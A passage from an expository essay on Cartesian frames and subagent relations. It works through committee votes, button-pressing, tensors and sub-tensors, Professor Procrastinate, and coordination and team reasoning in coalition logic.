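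C is a multiplicative subagent of D if every option of D occurs somewhere in the game Z, and an additive subagent if Z has only one column.

If there is only one column, nobody else contributes to D's decision. Each option of C is then an option of D, and C faces the same environment with fewer options. Garrabrant and colleagues call this relation "additive" because adding the missing options restores the larger agent. In their example, the driver with two roads is an additive subagent of the driver with three, and we can think of her as having committed not to take the country road.

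A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. Ana is one because both of the committee's options occur in her game with Ben and Cleo. "Multiplicative" refers to the Cartesian product, since a team's options are combinations of its members' options. Externalising produces the same relation.

*Cartesian Frames Definitions* also uses family terms for what a subagent leaves out. The rest of a player's team is a "sister" of the player. An agent that has made a commitment has a "brother" that chooses from the options the commitment ruled out. In Garrabrant's example, an agent commits to taking an umbrella, and its brother is the counterfactual version that committed to leaving the umbrella at home.

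We can also tell the two kinds apart by their morphisms. For an additive subagent, one morphism produces all the columns, apart from duplicates. Ana is not an additive subagent of the committee, because each morphism produces only one of her three columns. For a multiplicative subagent, every option of the larger agent must be the translation of something. The driver with two roads does not meet this condition, because the country road would put 6s in her columns, and her matrix has no 6.

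If C is a multiplicative subagent of D, as a member is of a team, then D's environment is a multiplicative subagent of C's environment. For example, Ana is a member of the committee, and the committee's environment is the court. Ana's environment is the team of Ben, Cleo and the court, so the court is a member of that team. Commitments generally don't have this reversed relation between environments. One of the six equivalent definitions of multiplicative subagents in the online list is that C is a subagent of D and D's environment is a subagent of C's environment.

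### Every subagent is a member of a committed agent

Many subagents are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative, but every subagent relation can be split into one step of each kind. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in their decomposition theorem, which states that C is a subagent of D if and only if there is an agent M such that C is a multiplicative subagent of M and M is an additive subagent of D.

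The proof constructs M from the game Z. Some of D's options may not occur anywhere in Z, meaning that C and the rest of the team never bring them about. M is D with the rows for those options deleted. It has the same environment as D and a subset of D's options, so it is an additive subagent of D. Every option of M occurs in Z, so C is a multiplicative subagent of M. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and the subagent relation is transitive.

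Garrabrant's example is a group of children, including Alice, who are deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. Before they decide, the group is one agent whose options include everything it could do in either sport. If it chooses football, it becomes a committed agent with only the football options. Alice the football player is then a member of that team. She is a different agent from Alice the baseball player because she has different options and a different environment, so each needs a separate frame.

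Here, the group has to make the commitment. If Alice alone committed to football, her frame would still include the columns in which the other children play baseball, so she would not have a footballer's environment.

Garrabrant admits that the decomposition may feel less natural in other cases. The intermediate agent M always exists as a matrix, but it need not correspond to any actual agreement.

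### Two agents that are each part of the other

Unlike ordinary parts and wholes, two different agents can each be a subagent of the other. In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a team that has to choose between cake and pie. Alice, the leader, can choose either one or leave the decision to Bob.

| Alice | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| choose cake | cake | cake |
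| choose pie | pie | pie |
| leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

The team of Alice and Bob has a smaller matrix, with one row for cake, one for pie, and a single column. Alice is a member of the team, so she is a multiplicative subagent of it. If she commits not to delegate, she loses her third row and the two columns become identical. Merging them gives the team's matrix, so the team is an additive subagent of Alice.

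The committee example has the same two matrices. Replacing "cake" with "pass" and "pie" with "fail" turns Alice's table into that of Ana and Ben under majority rule, with Cleo in Bob's place. Ana and Ben are therefore a subagent of the whole committee, and by the covering test the committee is also a subagent of Ana and Ben. If we translate the committee's "pass" into "both yes" and its "fail" into "both no", each of Ana and Ben's columns produces (pass, fail), the committee's only column.

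Two agents in this position can force the same sets, provided each has at least one possible environment. Garrabrant has no simple description of when two frames are mutual subagents. He notes that Alice's third row is like a mixed strategy in game theory, with Bob as a random bit, and he conjectures that mutual subagents with finitely many options differ only by rows roughly like this one. He has a counterexample for infinite frames.

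When the set of worlds is {pass, fail}, Cleo is a subagent of the committee and the committee is a subagent of Ana and Ben, so by transitivity Cleo is, oddly, a subagent of a pair she doesn't belong to. The test only shows that Ana and Ben's decision *could* be the outcome of a game in which some player has Cleo's powers over the result. It doesn't show who that player is, because the worlds don't include who voted for what.

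If each world is a full record of the votes, this no longer happens. Cleo can then force "Cleo votes yes", and Ana and Ben cannot, so she is not their subagent. The whole committee can force the record YYY, and the pair cannot, so the committee is no longer a subagent of the pair. The pair is still a subagent of the committee, as it should be. A modeller who wants the relation to track real membership therefore needs worlds detailed enough to distinguish the members' choices.

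### What a commitment does to everybody else

A commitment deletes rows from an agent's matrix and keeps every column, so it can never add to what that agent can force. But the committed agent is also part of other agents' environments, so the same commitment deletes columns from their matrices.

If Ben binds himself to vote yes under majority rule, Ana's matrix loses the two columns in which he votes no.

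| | Cleo yes | Cleo no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yes | pass | pass |
| Ana no | pass | fail |

Ana can now force passage alone, although she has no new options. Cleo gains the same power. The other coalitions follow from the definitions.

| Coalition | Can force, before | Can force, after |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | neither result | neither result |
| Ana or Cleo alone | neither result | passage only |
| Ben and one other member | both results | passage only |
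| Ana and Cleo | both results | both results |
| all three | both results | both results |

Only coalitions with Ben lose power over the result, and only coalitions without Ben gain it. The same is true of any commitment, because it leaves fewer rows for a coalition that contains the committed member and fewer columns for a coalition that doesn't.

Ben's commitment reduces what he can force over the full records of the vote, but not over {pass, fail}, where he could force neither result to begin with. Before the commitment, Ben and Ana could each force 31 of the 256 sets of records. Afterwards, Ben can force only 16, the sets that contain every record in which he votes yes. Ana can force 112, because her ballot now narrows the outcome to two records instead of four.

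After Ben's commitment, Ana can force something that she could not force before, so she is not a subagent of her earlier self. By the decomposition theorem, she is a member of a committed committee, which as a whole has given up the four records in which Ben votes no.

Whether Ben's commitment was wise is a separate question. It lets each of his colleagues guarantee that the motion passes, which is useful to him if he wants it to pass, but if he later changes his mind, he can no longer help either of them stop it. The commitment also has to be binding. If Ben promises to vote yes but could still break his promise, the row for voting no stays in his matrix, the columns where he votes no stay in Ana's, and nobody gains a guarantee.

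An agent can also commit to an outcome instead of a list of options. In *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, committing to a set S means keeping only the options that force S. Under majority rule, with nobody else bound, Ana can commit to "Ana votes yes" but not to the motion passing, because none of her options forces it to pass and she would be left with no options. For the driver with three roads, committing to "5 or better" leaves the highway and the country road.

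The list has a companion operation that keeps only the options that do *not* force S. This is weaker than committing to prevent S. If the driver applies it to "5 or better", she keeps only the seaside road, which still gives her a 5 when it is cloudy and a 7 when it is sunny.

### Professor Procrastinate

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the subagent relation can also hold between the same agent at different times, as when someone makes a commitment and later lives with it. Without a commitment, it is less clear whether a person's later choices belong to the agent who is deciding now. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a case of this kind in 1986, and moral philosophers have argued about it since.

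Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and he has the time. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write it. The worst outcome would be for him to accept and not write it, and that is what would happen if he accepted, because he would keep putting it off even though nothing would stop him from writing. Should he accept?

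Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted.

In terms of frames, we can read this as a disagreement over where the agent ends, though this reading is not Jackson and Pargetter's own. If the agent is the professor over the whole period from his reply to the deadline, his later choice is one of his options, and nothing is left for the environment.

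| Professor over the whole period | |
|---|---|
| accept and write | his review |
| accept and put it off | no review |
| decline | somebody else's review |

This agent can force the best outcome, and a possibilist recommends the reply in the best row. If the agent is only the professor who answers the letter today, then what he would do later is part of the environment.

| Professor today | would write | would put it off |
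|---|---|---|
| accept | his review | no review |
| decline | somebody else's review | somebody else's review |

Today's professor is a multiplicative subagent of the professor over the whole period, because he and his later self form a team. Like Ana, he cannot force everything the team can. By declining, he can guarantee that somebody else writes the review, but accepting doesn't guarantee that a review gets written or that none does.

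The second table includes a column in which he would write, and in that column accepting is better. The actualist's answer also depends on a prediction that he would put off writing, which removes that column and leaves a choice between no review and somebody else's. A frame contains no predictions, so this one has to come from outside the theory.

Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to accept *and* write, but that he ought not to accept. This looks paradoxical, but it is consistent because the two frames describe agents with different options. "Accept and write" is the best row for the professor over the whole period, and "decline" is the better row for the professor today, given the prediction.

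The disagreement still remains, because the professor can send only one reply. Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty by pointing to his own future laziness as if it were outside his control. Actualists object that a professor who follows the possibilist's advice predictably brings about the worst of the three outcomes. The theory of frames cannot settle this, because it assumes that the agent can choose freely among its rows, and the two sides dispute whether today's professor is entitled to assume this about his later conduct.

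A prediction that he will put the work off differs from a commitment to do so. Possibilists advise him to accept because the larger frame still contains the row "accept and write". If he had bound himself never to write the review, that row would be missing even from the larger frame, and possibilists would also tell him to decline.

A commitment in the other direction would also let the two sides agree. Suppose that when the professor accepts, he can also make it impossible to put the review off, with no drawback. Today's professor then has a third row, "accept and bind himself", which leads to his review in both columns. He can now force the best outcome without relying on his later self, so both actualists and possibilists can recommend this option. Removing an option from the later professor gives the earlier one a guarantee, just as Ana gained one when Ben could no longer vote no.

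## Rebuilding a team from its members' points of view

The subagent test requires both the member's frame and the team's, but often only the members' frames are available. For example, an auditor might ask each employee what they can bring about, and then have to work out what they could do together. Lists of what each member can force are not enough, because two committees can have the same lists and still give a pair of members different joint powers. A frame contains more than such a list because it has an entry for every combination of options. Whether the members' frames are enough to work out what the members could do together depends on how much detail the worlds contain.

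### A button that either of two people can press

Rohin Shah's newsletter gives an example in which Alice and Bob each decide whether to press a big red button. The only possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed", and one press is enough to make the world "pressed".

| Alice | somebody else presses | nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| press | pressed | pressed |
| hold back | pressed | not pressed |

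Alice can force the button to be pressed but cannot prevent it from being pressed, and Bob's frame is the same. If nobody else can reach the button, the pair's frame has a single column.

| Alice and Bob | nobody else can press |
|---|---|
| at least one presses | pressed |
| neither presses | not pressed |

Together, Alice and Bob control the button. If a third person, Charlie, can also press it, Alice's environment consists of what Bob and Charlie do, which gives four columns. Somebody else presses in three of them, so those three are identical, and deleting the duplicates gives the same matrix as before. The same is true for Bob. But the pair's frame gains a column in which Charlie presses, and there the world is "pressed" even if neither Alice nor Bob presses, so the pair can still force "pressed" but can no longer prevent it.

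So Alice's frame is the same in both situations, and so is Bob's, but together they control the button in only one. We cannot calculate from these two frames alone which situation we are in.

### The tensor

The standard way to combine two agents into a team is the tensor. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post in Garrabrant's sequence, defines it for frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) as

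C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D\*), ⋄), where (a, b) ⋄ (g, h) = a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a).

Here D\* is the dual of D, with agent and environment swapped, and hom(C, D\*) is the set of all morphisms (translations between frames) from C to D\*. Each team option combines one option from each member. An environment for the team is a pair of functions, g and h. The function h maps Bob's option to the column that Alice then faces, and g maps Alice's option to the column that Bob then faces. The equation requires the two functions to lead to the same world.

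If neither frame has duplicate columns, we can find the team's environments by filling in a grid with Alice's options down the side and Bob's along the top. Each column of the grid fixes what Bob does, so it must be a column of Alice's matrix. Each row fixes what Alice does, so it must match a column of Bob's matrix when read from left to right. Every grid that meets both conditions is one of the team's environments.

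For the button, both matrices have the same two columns, (pressed, pressed) and (pressed, not pressed). Every row and column of the grid must therefore begin with "pressed".

| | Bob presses | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice holds back | pressed | ? |

This settles every cell except the last, which can be either world. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of functions (g, h), only the two that correspond to these grids are morphisms. The tensor therefore has four rows and two columns.

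| | pressed if either presses | pressed regardless |
|---|---|---|
| both press | pressed | pressed |
| only Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| only Bob presses | pressed | pressed |
| neither presses | not pressed | pressed |

The right-hand column represents Charlie, or anything else, setting off the button. The tensor includes this column because nothing in the two frames rules it out. If only Alice and Bob can press the button, the column is spurious, and including it makes the team appear to lack a power it has.

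### Deleting spurious environments

A sub-tensor is a tensor with some of its columns deleted, but not so many that the members' own frames change. Let X be the set of environments we keep. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* requires that if we move Bob's choice back into the environment, so that Alice faces B × X, we get her original frame, up to duplicates. The same must hold for Bob when we move Alice's choice back.

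The tensor for the button has two environments, so there are four possible choices of X.

| Environments kept | Does Alice's frame come back? | Can the pair prevent "pressed"? |
|---|---|---|
| only "pressed if either presses" | yes | yes |
| both | yes, after deleting duplicates | no |
| only "pressed regardless" | no, "not pressed" never occurs | not a sub-tensor |
| none | no | not a sub-tensor |

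Two choices qualify, the situation without Charlie and the situation with him. We can therefore use the definition of a sub-tensor to find which teams are compatible with the members' frames, but someone who knows the situation has to choose between them.

Some conclusions don't depend on that choice. Deleting columns never takes a guarantee away from an agent, so every sub-tensor's agent can force whatever the full tensor's agent can. Alice and Bob can force "pressed", for example. The full tensor therefore gives a cautious estimate of the team's power, which suits anyone who wants to rely on the team. Anyone worried about what the team might do could underestimate it, because a smaller sub-tensor may give the same people more power. A safety inspector who computed only the tensor would conclude that Alice and Bob cannot keep the button from going off, when perhaps they can.

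### What two committee members' frames leave open

In the button example, we could at least be certain that the pair had the power to force "pressed". But we can't infer anything about Ana and Ben's joint power over their committee's result from their individual frames. Under majority rule, Ana and Ben each have a matrix over the worlds {pass, fail} with the columns (pass, pass), (pass, fail) and (fail, fail).

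*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* shows that a very different voting rule gives each voter the same matrix. In its example, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, then someone tosses a coin. On heads, the majority wins. On tails, one of the three is chosen at random, and that person's vote decides. Jack's vote may still decide the result. It may also make no difference, because the coin lands heads and the others agree, or because it lands tails and one of them is chosen. His frame therefore has the same three columns.

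Two more rules, invented for comparison, also leave Ana and Ben with this matrix.

| Rule | Can Ana and Ben force passage? | Can they force failure? |
|---|---|---|
| majority of three | yes | yes |
| Cleo can pass the motion alone; otherwise it needs both Ana and Ben | yes | no |
| Cleo can veto the motion; otherwise one yes from Ana or Ben is enough | no | yes |
| coin toss between majority rule and a random dictator | no | no |

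Under the veto rule, for instance, Ana faces (fail, fail) if Cleo uses the veto, (pass, pass) if Cleo doesn't and Ben votes yes, and (pass, fail) if Cleo doesn't and Ben votes no. These are the same three columns as under majority rule. Each of the four rules puts the pair in a different one of Wang's four categories, from full control to full inability, although neither member's frame changes.

The tensor of Ana's and Ben's frames has six environments. Each is a way to get a result from their two ballots in which a yes vote never hurts the motion:

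- it always fails;
- it needs both of them;
- Ana decides;
- Ben decides;
- one yes is enough;
- it always passes.

Under majority rule, only two of these are real. If Cleo votes no, the motion needs yes votes from both Ana and Ben, and if she votes yes, it needs only one of them. The other four are spurious, and two of them are enough to deprive the pair of all control. Ana and Ben cannot force the motion through if it might fail however they vote, and they cannot stop it if it might pass however they vote.

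Of the 64 possible selections of these six environments, 40 meet the sub-tensor condition, which means they give both members their own frames back. The problem grows when we add Cleo's frame, because the tensor of all three frames has 20 environments, one for every rule on three ballots in which changing a vote to yes never turns a pass into a failure. The actual committee has only one environment, majority rule.

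### Recording who did what

Now let the worlds record who pressed the button. If Alice and Bob are the only people who can, there are four worlds.

| Alice | Bob presses | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| press | both pressed | only Alice pressed |
| hold back | only Bob pressed | nobody pressed |

The cell of the team's grid where both press must contain a world that is in both Alice's and Bob's "press" rows, and the only such world is "both pressed". The same reasoning determines the other three cells, so only one grid is possible and the tensor has one environment. Deleting that environment would leave no worlds, so the tensor itself is the only sub-tensor. We have recovered the team's frame from its members' frames, and the team controls the button. Shah draws the same contrast between worlds that record only whether the button was pressed and worlds that record who pressed it.

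Adding detail to the worlds doesn't remove outsiders who really exist. If Charlie can press as well, the worlds must also record whether he does, and the tensor correctly has two environments. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* works through the equivalent case for the party vote, with the full list of supporters as the world. Jack's and Kate's frames each have two rows and four columns, so there are 16 functions in each direction and 256 pairs. Only two of these pairs are morphisms, one for each way Luke can vote. The resulting frame is the dual of Luke's, as expected, because Luke's environment is the team of Jack and Kate.

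We can see why in the grid for Ana and Ben. Every column of Ana's matrix fixes both Ben's ballot and Cleo's, so Cleo's ballot is the same in both cells of any column of the grid. By the same argument from Ben's matrix, it is the same in both cells of any row. So Cleo votes the same way in all four cells. That leaves one grid in which she votes yes and one in which she votes no. We need both to recover Ana's four columns, because each contains only two of them.

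The coarse frames lost this information. A column such as (pass, pass) might mean that Ben and Cleo both voted yes, or that Cleo could pass the motion alone, and without the ballots the two cases give the same column.

For the same reason, the order of operations matters. If we combine Ana's and Ben's frames over the full records and then merge the records into "pass" and "fail", we get the correct frame, which has two environments. If we merge the records first, we get a frame with six environments. The practical rule is to record individual choices, then combine the members' frames, and only then merge the records.

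The record doesn't always need to contain names. Suppose the worlds are the possible numbers of yes votes, from 0 to 3. Ana's columns are then (3, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 0), because her yes always adds one to the count, and Ben's are the same. If the cell where both vote yes contains 3, the remaining cells must be 2, 2 and 1. If it contains 2, they must be 1, 1 and 0. It can't contain 1, because the last cell would then be −1. The tensor has two environments, one for each way Cleo can vote, and both are needed to restore the members' frames. A published tally is therefore enough to rebuild the pair, even if the ballots are secret.

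Recording every individual choice is safe, but coarser worlds are sometimes enough. In the concertgoers example, the world "apart" leaves out who went where. Yet each person's matrix has only the columns (both at Bach, apart) and (apart, both at Stravinsky), and only one grid fits them. The tensor therefore shows that the pair can guarantee to meet, which does not follow from superadditivity and the lists of what each person can force.

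### Choosing one agent or directing both

The tensor describes a supervisor who directs both agents at once, while the sum describes a supervisor who has to pick one of them. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates the difference with an AI supervisor that can override the controls of a mining robot and a drilling robot. The supervisor operates both robots together in the tensor, but in the sum it picks one robot and chooses its action while the other carries on by itself.

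The sum of C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) is

C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄),

where A ⊔ B contains all the options of both agents, kept separate. An environment is a pair (e, f). The result is a · e if the supervisor picks an option a from A, and b ⋆ f if it picks an option b from B. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, an earlier post in the sequence, gives the example of Rebecca, who is thinking about her opening move in chess but could instead put her plate on the board and have lunch. Rebecca the chess player and Rebecca the eater are two agents with different options, and their sum is the Rebecca who can choose between a game and a meal. Her environment needs a response to either.

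The sum can force a set exactly when one of the two agents can force it alone, provided that both have at least one possible environment. This is because every row of the sum comes from one of the original matrices and contains the same worlds as before. A supervisor who can direct either Alice or Bob, but not both, can force the button to be pressed but cannot prevent it, because if the supervisor makes Alice hold back, Bob may press. A supervisor who directs both can prevent it, as long as nobody else can press.

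Sums can have spurious environments too. The umbrella carrier who doesn't look out of the window ought to be the sum of two carriers, one committed to taking the umbrella and one committed to leaving it. Each of these has one row and two columns, so their sum has two rows and four columns.

| | rain | sun | rain only if umbrella | rain only if no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us | ur | us |
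| no umbrella | nr | ns | ns | nr |

The last two columns would make sense only if the weather reacted to the umbrella. A sub-sum can delete such columns as long as both original frames can still be recovered, which is the same condition a sub-tensor must meet. Seven selections of columns qualify here, including one that keeps only the two absurd columns.

The choice among sub-sums never affects what the supervisor can force, because forcing depends only on which worlds a row contains, and each row must keep the same set of worlds for the original frames to be recoverable. The choice can still affect whether the supervisor has a good reply to each environment. For example, in an environment where it rains exactly when the carrier has no umbrella, neither option makes the umbrella match the weather. The choice among sub-tensors can also affect what the supervisor can force.

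Alice's dinner shows that the two operations also suit different pairs of agents. One agent picks a recipe and another picks a restaurant. Their sum has five rows and one column, which is exactly Alice's original frame. Their tensor has six rows and no columns, because no world could result from cooking soup and eating at the Thai restaurant on the same evening. A tensor has no columns whenever one agent can force a set that the other can prevent. Every option in such a frame trivially forces every set, so a modeller should check that a tensor has at least one column before reading guarantees from its rows.

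The tensor does work for Alice's high-level planner and low-level policy, and it gives back her original frame, up to duplicates.

An empty tensor can also reveal that a modeller has counted somebody twice. If the worlds record who pressed the button, Alice can both force and prevent "Alice presses", so the tensor of her frame with itself has no environments. If the worlds record only whether anyone pressed, her frame is identical to Bob's. Its tensor with itself then has the same four rows and two columns as its tensor with Bob's frame, so these coarser frames can't show that Alice and Bob are two people.

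## What a guarantee leaves out: coordination, incentives and odds

Even with the right frame for a team, the definition of forcing, which *A Logic of Inability* (2026) also uses for Coalition Logic, only requires that some combination of the members' options guarantees the outcome. The members may not know which combination that is, and even if they do, each may prefer to do something else. The definition also doesn't account for how likely each column is, so a voter whose ballot often decides the result may count as unable to force anything.

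### Two people who want to meet

Dora and Emil each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They want to attend the same one and don't mind which. As a pair they can force this, because two of their four joint options put them at the same concert. But if they can't talk beforehand and each tosses a coin, they meet with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. If each picked at random from ten concerts, they would meet one time in ten.

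Hawke (2017), in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, describes two generals who can defeat an enemy only by attacking at the same time. They cannot send messages and haven't agreed on a time, so they may win by luck but cannot guarantee it. Coalition Logic still counts them as able to win, so Hawke concludes that it tacitly assumes reliable communication within a coalition. He adds a second operator for what two players can guarantee without such communication.

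Hawke assumes that both players know the game, share the goal, and never choose an option that makes the goal impossible. An option is "solidary" if the other player has at least one reply that reaches the goal. The pair can guarantee the goal without talking if one of them has an option that reaches it whichever solidary option the other chooses. The table below applies this definition to Dora and Emil, using the same patterns as three of Hawke's test games.

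| Shared goal | Joint options that reach it | Can they guarantee it without talking? |
|---|---|---|
| they hear the same concert | both Bach, both Stravinsky | no |
| at least one hears Bach | all except both Stravinsky | yes, either can choose Bach |
| both hear Bach | both Bach | yes, since Stravinsky would rule the goal out |

If both hear Bach, they hear the same concert. So without talking, the pair can guarantee the stronger result but not the weaker one, which breaks outcome monotonicity, one of Pauly's five conditions. This happens because the stronger goal specifies which concert to attend, so if both know the goal, neither has to guess. If the goal is only to meet, Dora can privately settle on Bach, but Emil can't know that she has.

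Superadditivity fails too. Dora and Emil can miss each other in two ways, and each person can rule out either one. Choosing Stravinsky lets Dora rule out "Dora at Bach, Emil at Stravinsky" and lets Emil rule out "Dora at Stravinsky, Emil at Bach", so they meet if both choose it. They also meet if both choose Bach, which swaps the outcomes they rule out, but without talking they cannot agree on which concert to choose.

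Whether a committee faces this problem depends on what its members want. If Ana and Ben both want the motion to pass and know that Cleo will vote no, each knows to vote yes. If they only want to vote the same way, perhaps to hide a quarrel, they are in the same position as Dora and Emil. Hawke's definition covers only two players, and he gives a three-player counterexample to the obvious extension.

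### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which one it is

A team can also lack information about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) doesn't cover the role of knowledge, but a separate line of work in logic does. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) begins with a traveller at a fork. One road leads to prosperity and the other to death, and she doesn't know which is which. She has a strategy for reaching prosperity and knows that she has one, but she doesn't know what it is.

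Their logic has separate operators for the existence of a strategy, for knowledge, and for know-how. They apply it to three voters, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, who choose left or right by majority. The example has three possible positions.

| Position | Majority vote that reaches the goal | Who cannot tell it from position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | Ana and Ben |
| 2 (the actual one) | right | |
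| 3 | right | Ben and Cleo |

Any two voters control the vote. Ana and Ben know that they can reach the goal, because they could both vote left in position 1 and both vote right in position 2. But they don't know how to reach it, because they can't tell these positions apart. Ben and Cleo do know how, because voting right works in both positions they consider possible.

The difference is once again the order of two quantifiers. A coalition knows that it has a strategy if

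for every position it can't rule out, some joint option reaches the goal,

and it knows how to reach the goal if

some joint option reaches the goal in every position it can't rule out.

These are the patterns of beta- and alpha-effectivity, with the unknown position replacing the environment. A modeller can therefore represent ignorance of facts in a frame by giving each possible position its own column. The traveller's frame then has two rows and two columns, and neither row guarantees prosperity.

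This does not work when one team member doesn't know what another will choose. In the frame for Dora and Emil as a pair, Emil's choice is part of the row, so no column can represent Dora's uncertainty about it. That uncertainty appears only in Dora's own frame, where Emil's choice is part of the environment.

Naumov and Tao credit a coalition with everything its members would know if they pooled their information, which logicians call distributed knowledge. By this standard, Ana and Cleo also know how to reach the goal. Ana can rule out position 3 and Cleo can rule out position 1, leaving only position 2. But Ana doesn't know which way to vote until Cleo tells her. Naumov and Tao think distributed knowledge suits a panel of experts who meet to work out a strategy. The two generals may instead need common knowledge, where everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and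 so on.

Ågotnes and Alechina's logic can express that a group is able to turn its distributed knowledge into something each member knows. A group with that ability could close the gap between Ana and Cleo before the vote. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes introduce a separate operator for "practical" or "constructive" knowledge of what agents can achieve, and evaluate formulas at sets of states instead of single states.

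*Representing Strategies* (Duijf and Broersen, 2016) examines each member's part in a coalition's strategy. In the standard definition, the strategy is "uniform" if each member's part prescribes the same action in any two situations that this member cannot tell apart. Ana can follow the instruction "vote right" because it doesn't depend on a distinction she can't make. Whether she has a reason to follow it depends on who knows that the plan works, and the members can share that knowledge in different ways.

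Knowledge of a plan can also change what an action communicates. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) describes a card game in which one player can infer another's card from her move only if he knows her strategy. She can count on that inference only if she knows that he knows her strategy.

Separate coalitions also cannot always combine what they know how to do. They can in Naumov and Tao's logic, where every plan takes one step. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) allows plans with several steps, and there the combination can fail. One coalition's plan may take more steps than the other's, so the two may not reach their goals at the same time. The combined actions may also be impossible to carry out, as with the gas mask.

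### The work game

Even if the members know which joint option to choose, they may not want to choose it. In their lecture *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, Pacuit and Roy (2010) describe a game between two colleagues who can each work hard or do the minimum. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | other works hard | other does the minimum |
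|---|---|---|
| works hard | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| does the minimum | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The pair can force a payoff of 3 each by both working hard. A colleague acting alone can force only 1, by doing the minimum, because working hard might bring 0.

But each of them gains by doing the minimum. Doing so gets them 4 instead of 3 if the other works hard, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also does the minimum. If both reason this way, they get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individual incentives conflicting with a common interest.

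Communication doesn't solve the problem, because each colleague can promise to work hard and still gain by breaking the promise. Hawke makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma and adds that the players would need binding commitments to a common goal. It would be enough for both colleagues to make the kind of commitment described earlier, which deletes the row for doing the minimum.

Philosophers have debated whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Garrabrant and colleagues propose using frames to study this question, because a frame gives the group its own options, so the same standard of rationality can apply to the group and its members. In the work game, each of the two colleagues picks the better row of their own matrix, but the resulting joint option is worse for both than another available option. Garrabrant and colleagues also ask how far a superagent's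 success depends on whether its subagents share its values. Answering this requires more than the frame, because a frame contains no values.

### "What should we do?"

*Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2006) reports that in experiments with money, between 40 and 50 per cent of participants typically cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they play anonymously and only once. One explanation is team reasoning, a theory developed by Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden, Natalie Gold and others. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", the question each player asks in ordinary game theory. They work out which combination of actions is best for the team, then do their own part of it.

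Pacuit and Roy compare individual and team reasoning. The individual reasoner does the minimum because it gives them a higher payoff whatever the other person does. For the team reasoner, Pacuit and Roy give each outcome one value for the team, which here equals the average of the two payoffs: 3 if both work hard, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. The team reasoner works hard because the team does best when both do.

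According to Gold and Sugden, a member should do their part of a combination A if it is common knowledge in the group that everyone identifies with the group, that everyone wants to maximise the same measure of the group's success, and that A is the only combination that maximises it. Dora and Emil can't use this reasoning to choose between Bach and Stravinsky, because meeting at either is equally good for them and so neither combination meets the last condition.

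Pacuit and Roy maintain that acting as a member of a group differs from acting individually on the group's preferences. A simpler explanation of cooperation would be that individuals care about each other. If each colleague in the work game cared about the average payoff, working hard would be better whatever the other did, and neither would have to reason as a team. Another version of the game in their lecture shows how team reasoning differs from caring about the average payoff.

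| | other works hard | other does the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| works hard | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| does the minimum | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. The two colleagues already have identical payoffs, so caring about each other changes nothing, and neither gains by switching to minimal work when both work hard. Standard theory doesn't imply that both will work hard, though that seems the obvious choice. Working hard is better for a player only if they think the other will work hard with probability above 1/4. Even if both players are rational and both know it, they may not believe this, because if each expected the other to do the minimum, each would be right to do the minimum too. Team reasoning leads directly to both working hard, because that combination is best for both.

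People have no trouble with such games. In an experiment that Gold and Sugden describe, 54 of 56 students chose the better option, both when the payoff ratio was ten to one and when it was only ten to nine. This fits team reasoning but doesn't prove it, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option will also pick the better one. Gold and Sugden accept that either kind of reasoning can produce this behaviour, but they find it unsatisfactory to explain success in such a simple game by some imperfection in the players' rationality.

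Bacharach and Sugden disagree about where the "we" comes from. Bacharach attributes it to a player's frame, the concepts that come to mind when the player thinks about the situation. Players don't choose their frame, and each thinks in terms of "we" with some probability ω. Team reasoners take into account that the other player may not be a team reasoner.

How much this matters in the original work game depends on the team's goal. If the goal is the average payoff, each person who works hard adds 1 to it, so team reasoners should work hard however small ω is. Suppose instead that the team cares about whoever does worse. The lower payoff is 3 if both work hard, 0 if only one does and 1 if neither does. If team reasoners work hard and everyone else does the minimum, its expected value is

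3ω² + (1 − ω)²,

compared with 1 if everybody does the minimum. Working hard is then the better plan only if ω is greater than 1/2.

Sugden presents team reasoning as something people may or may not endorse, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. In his account, team reasoners do their part only if they have some assurance that the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. The assurance can come from experience, as in a town where people regularly give directions to strangers.

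### Objections to team reasoning

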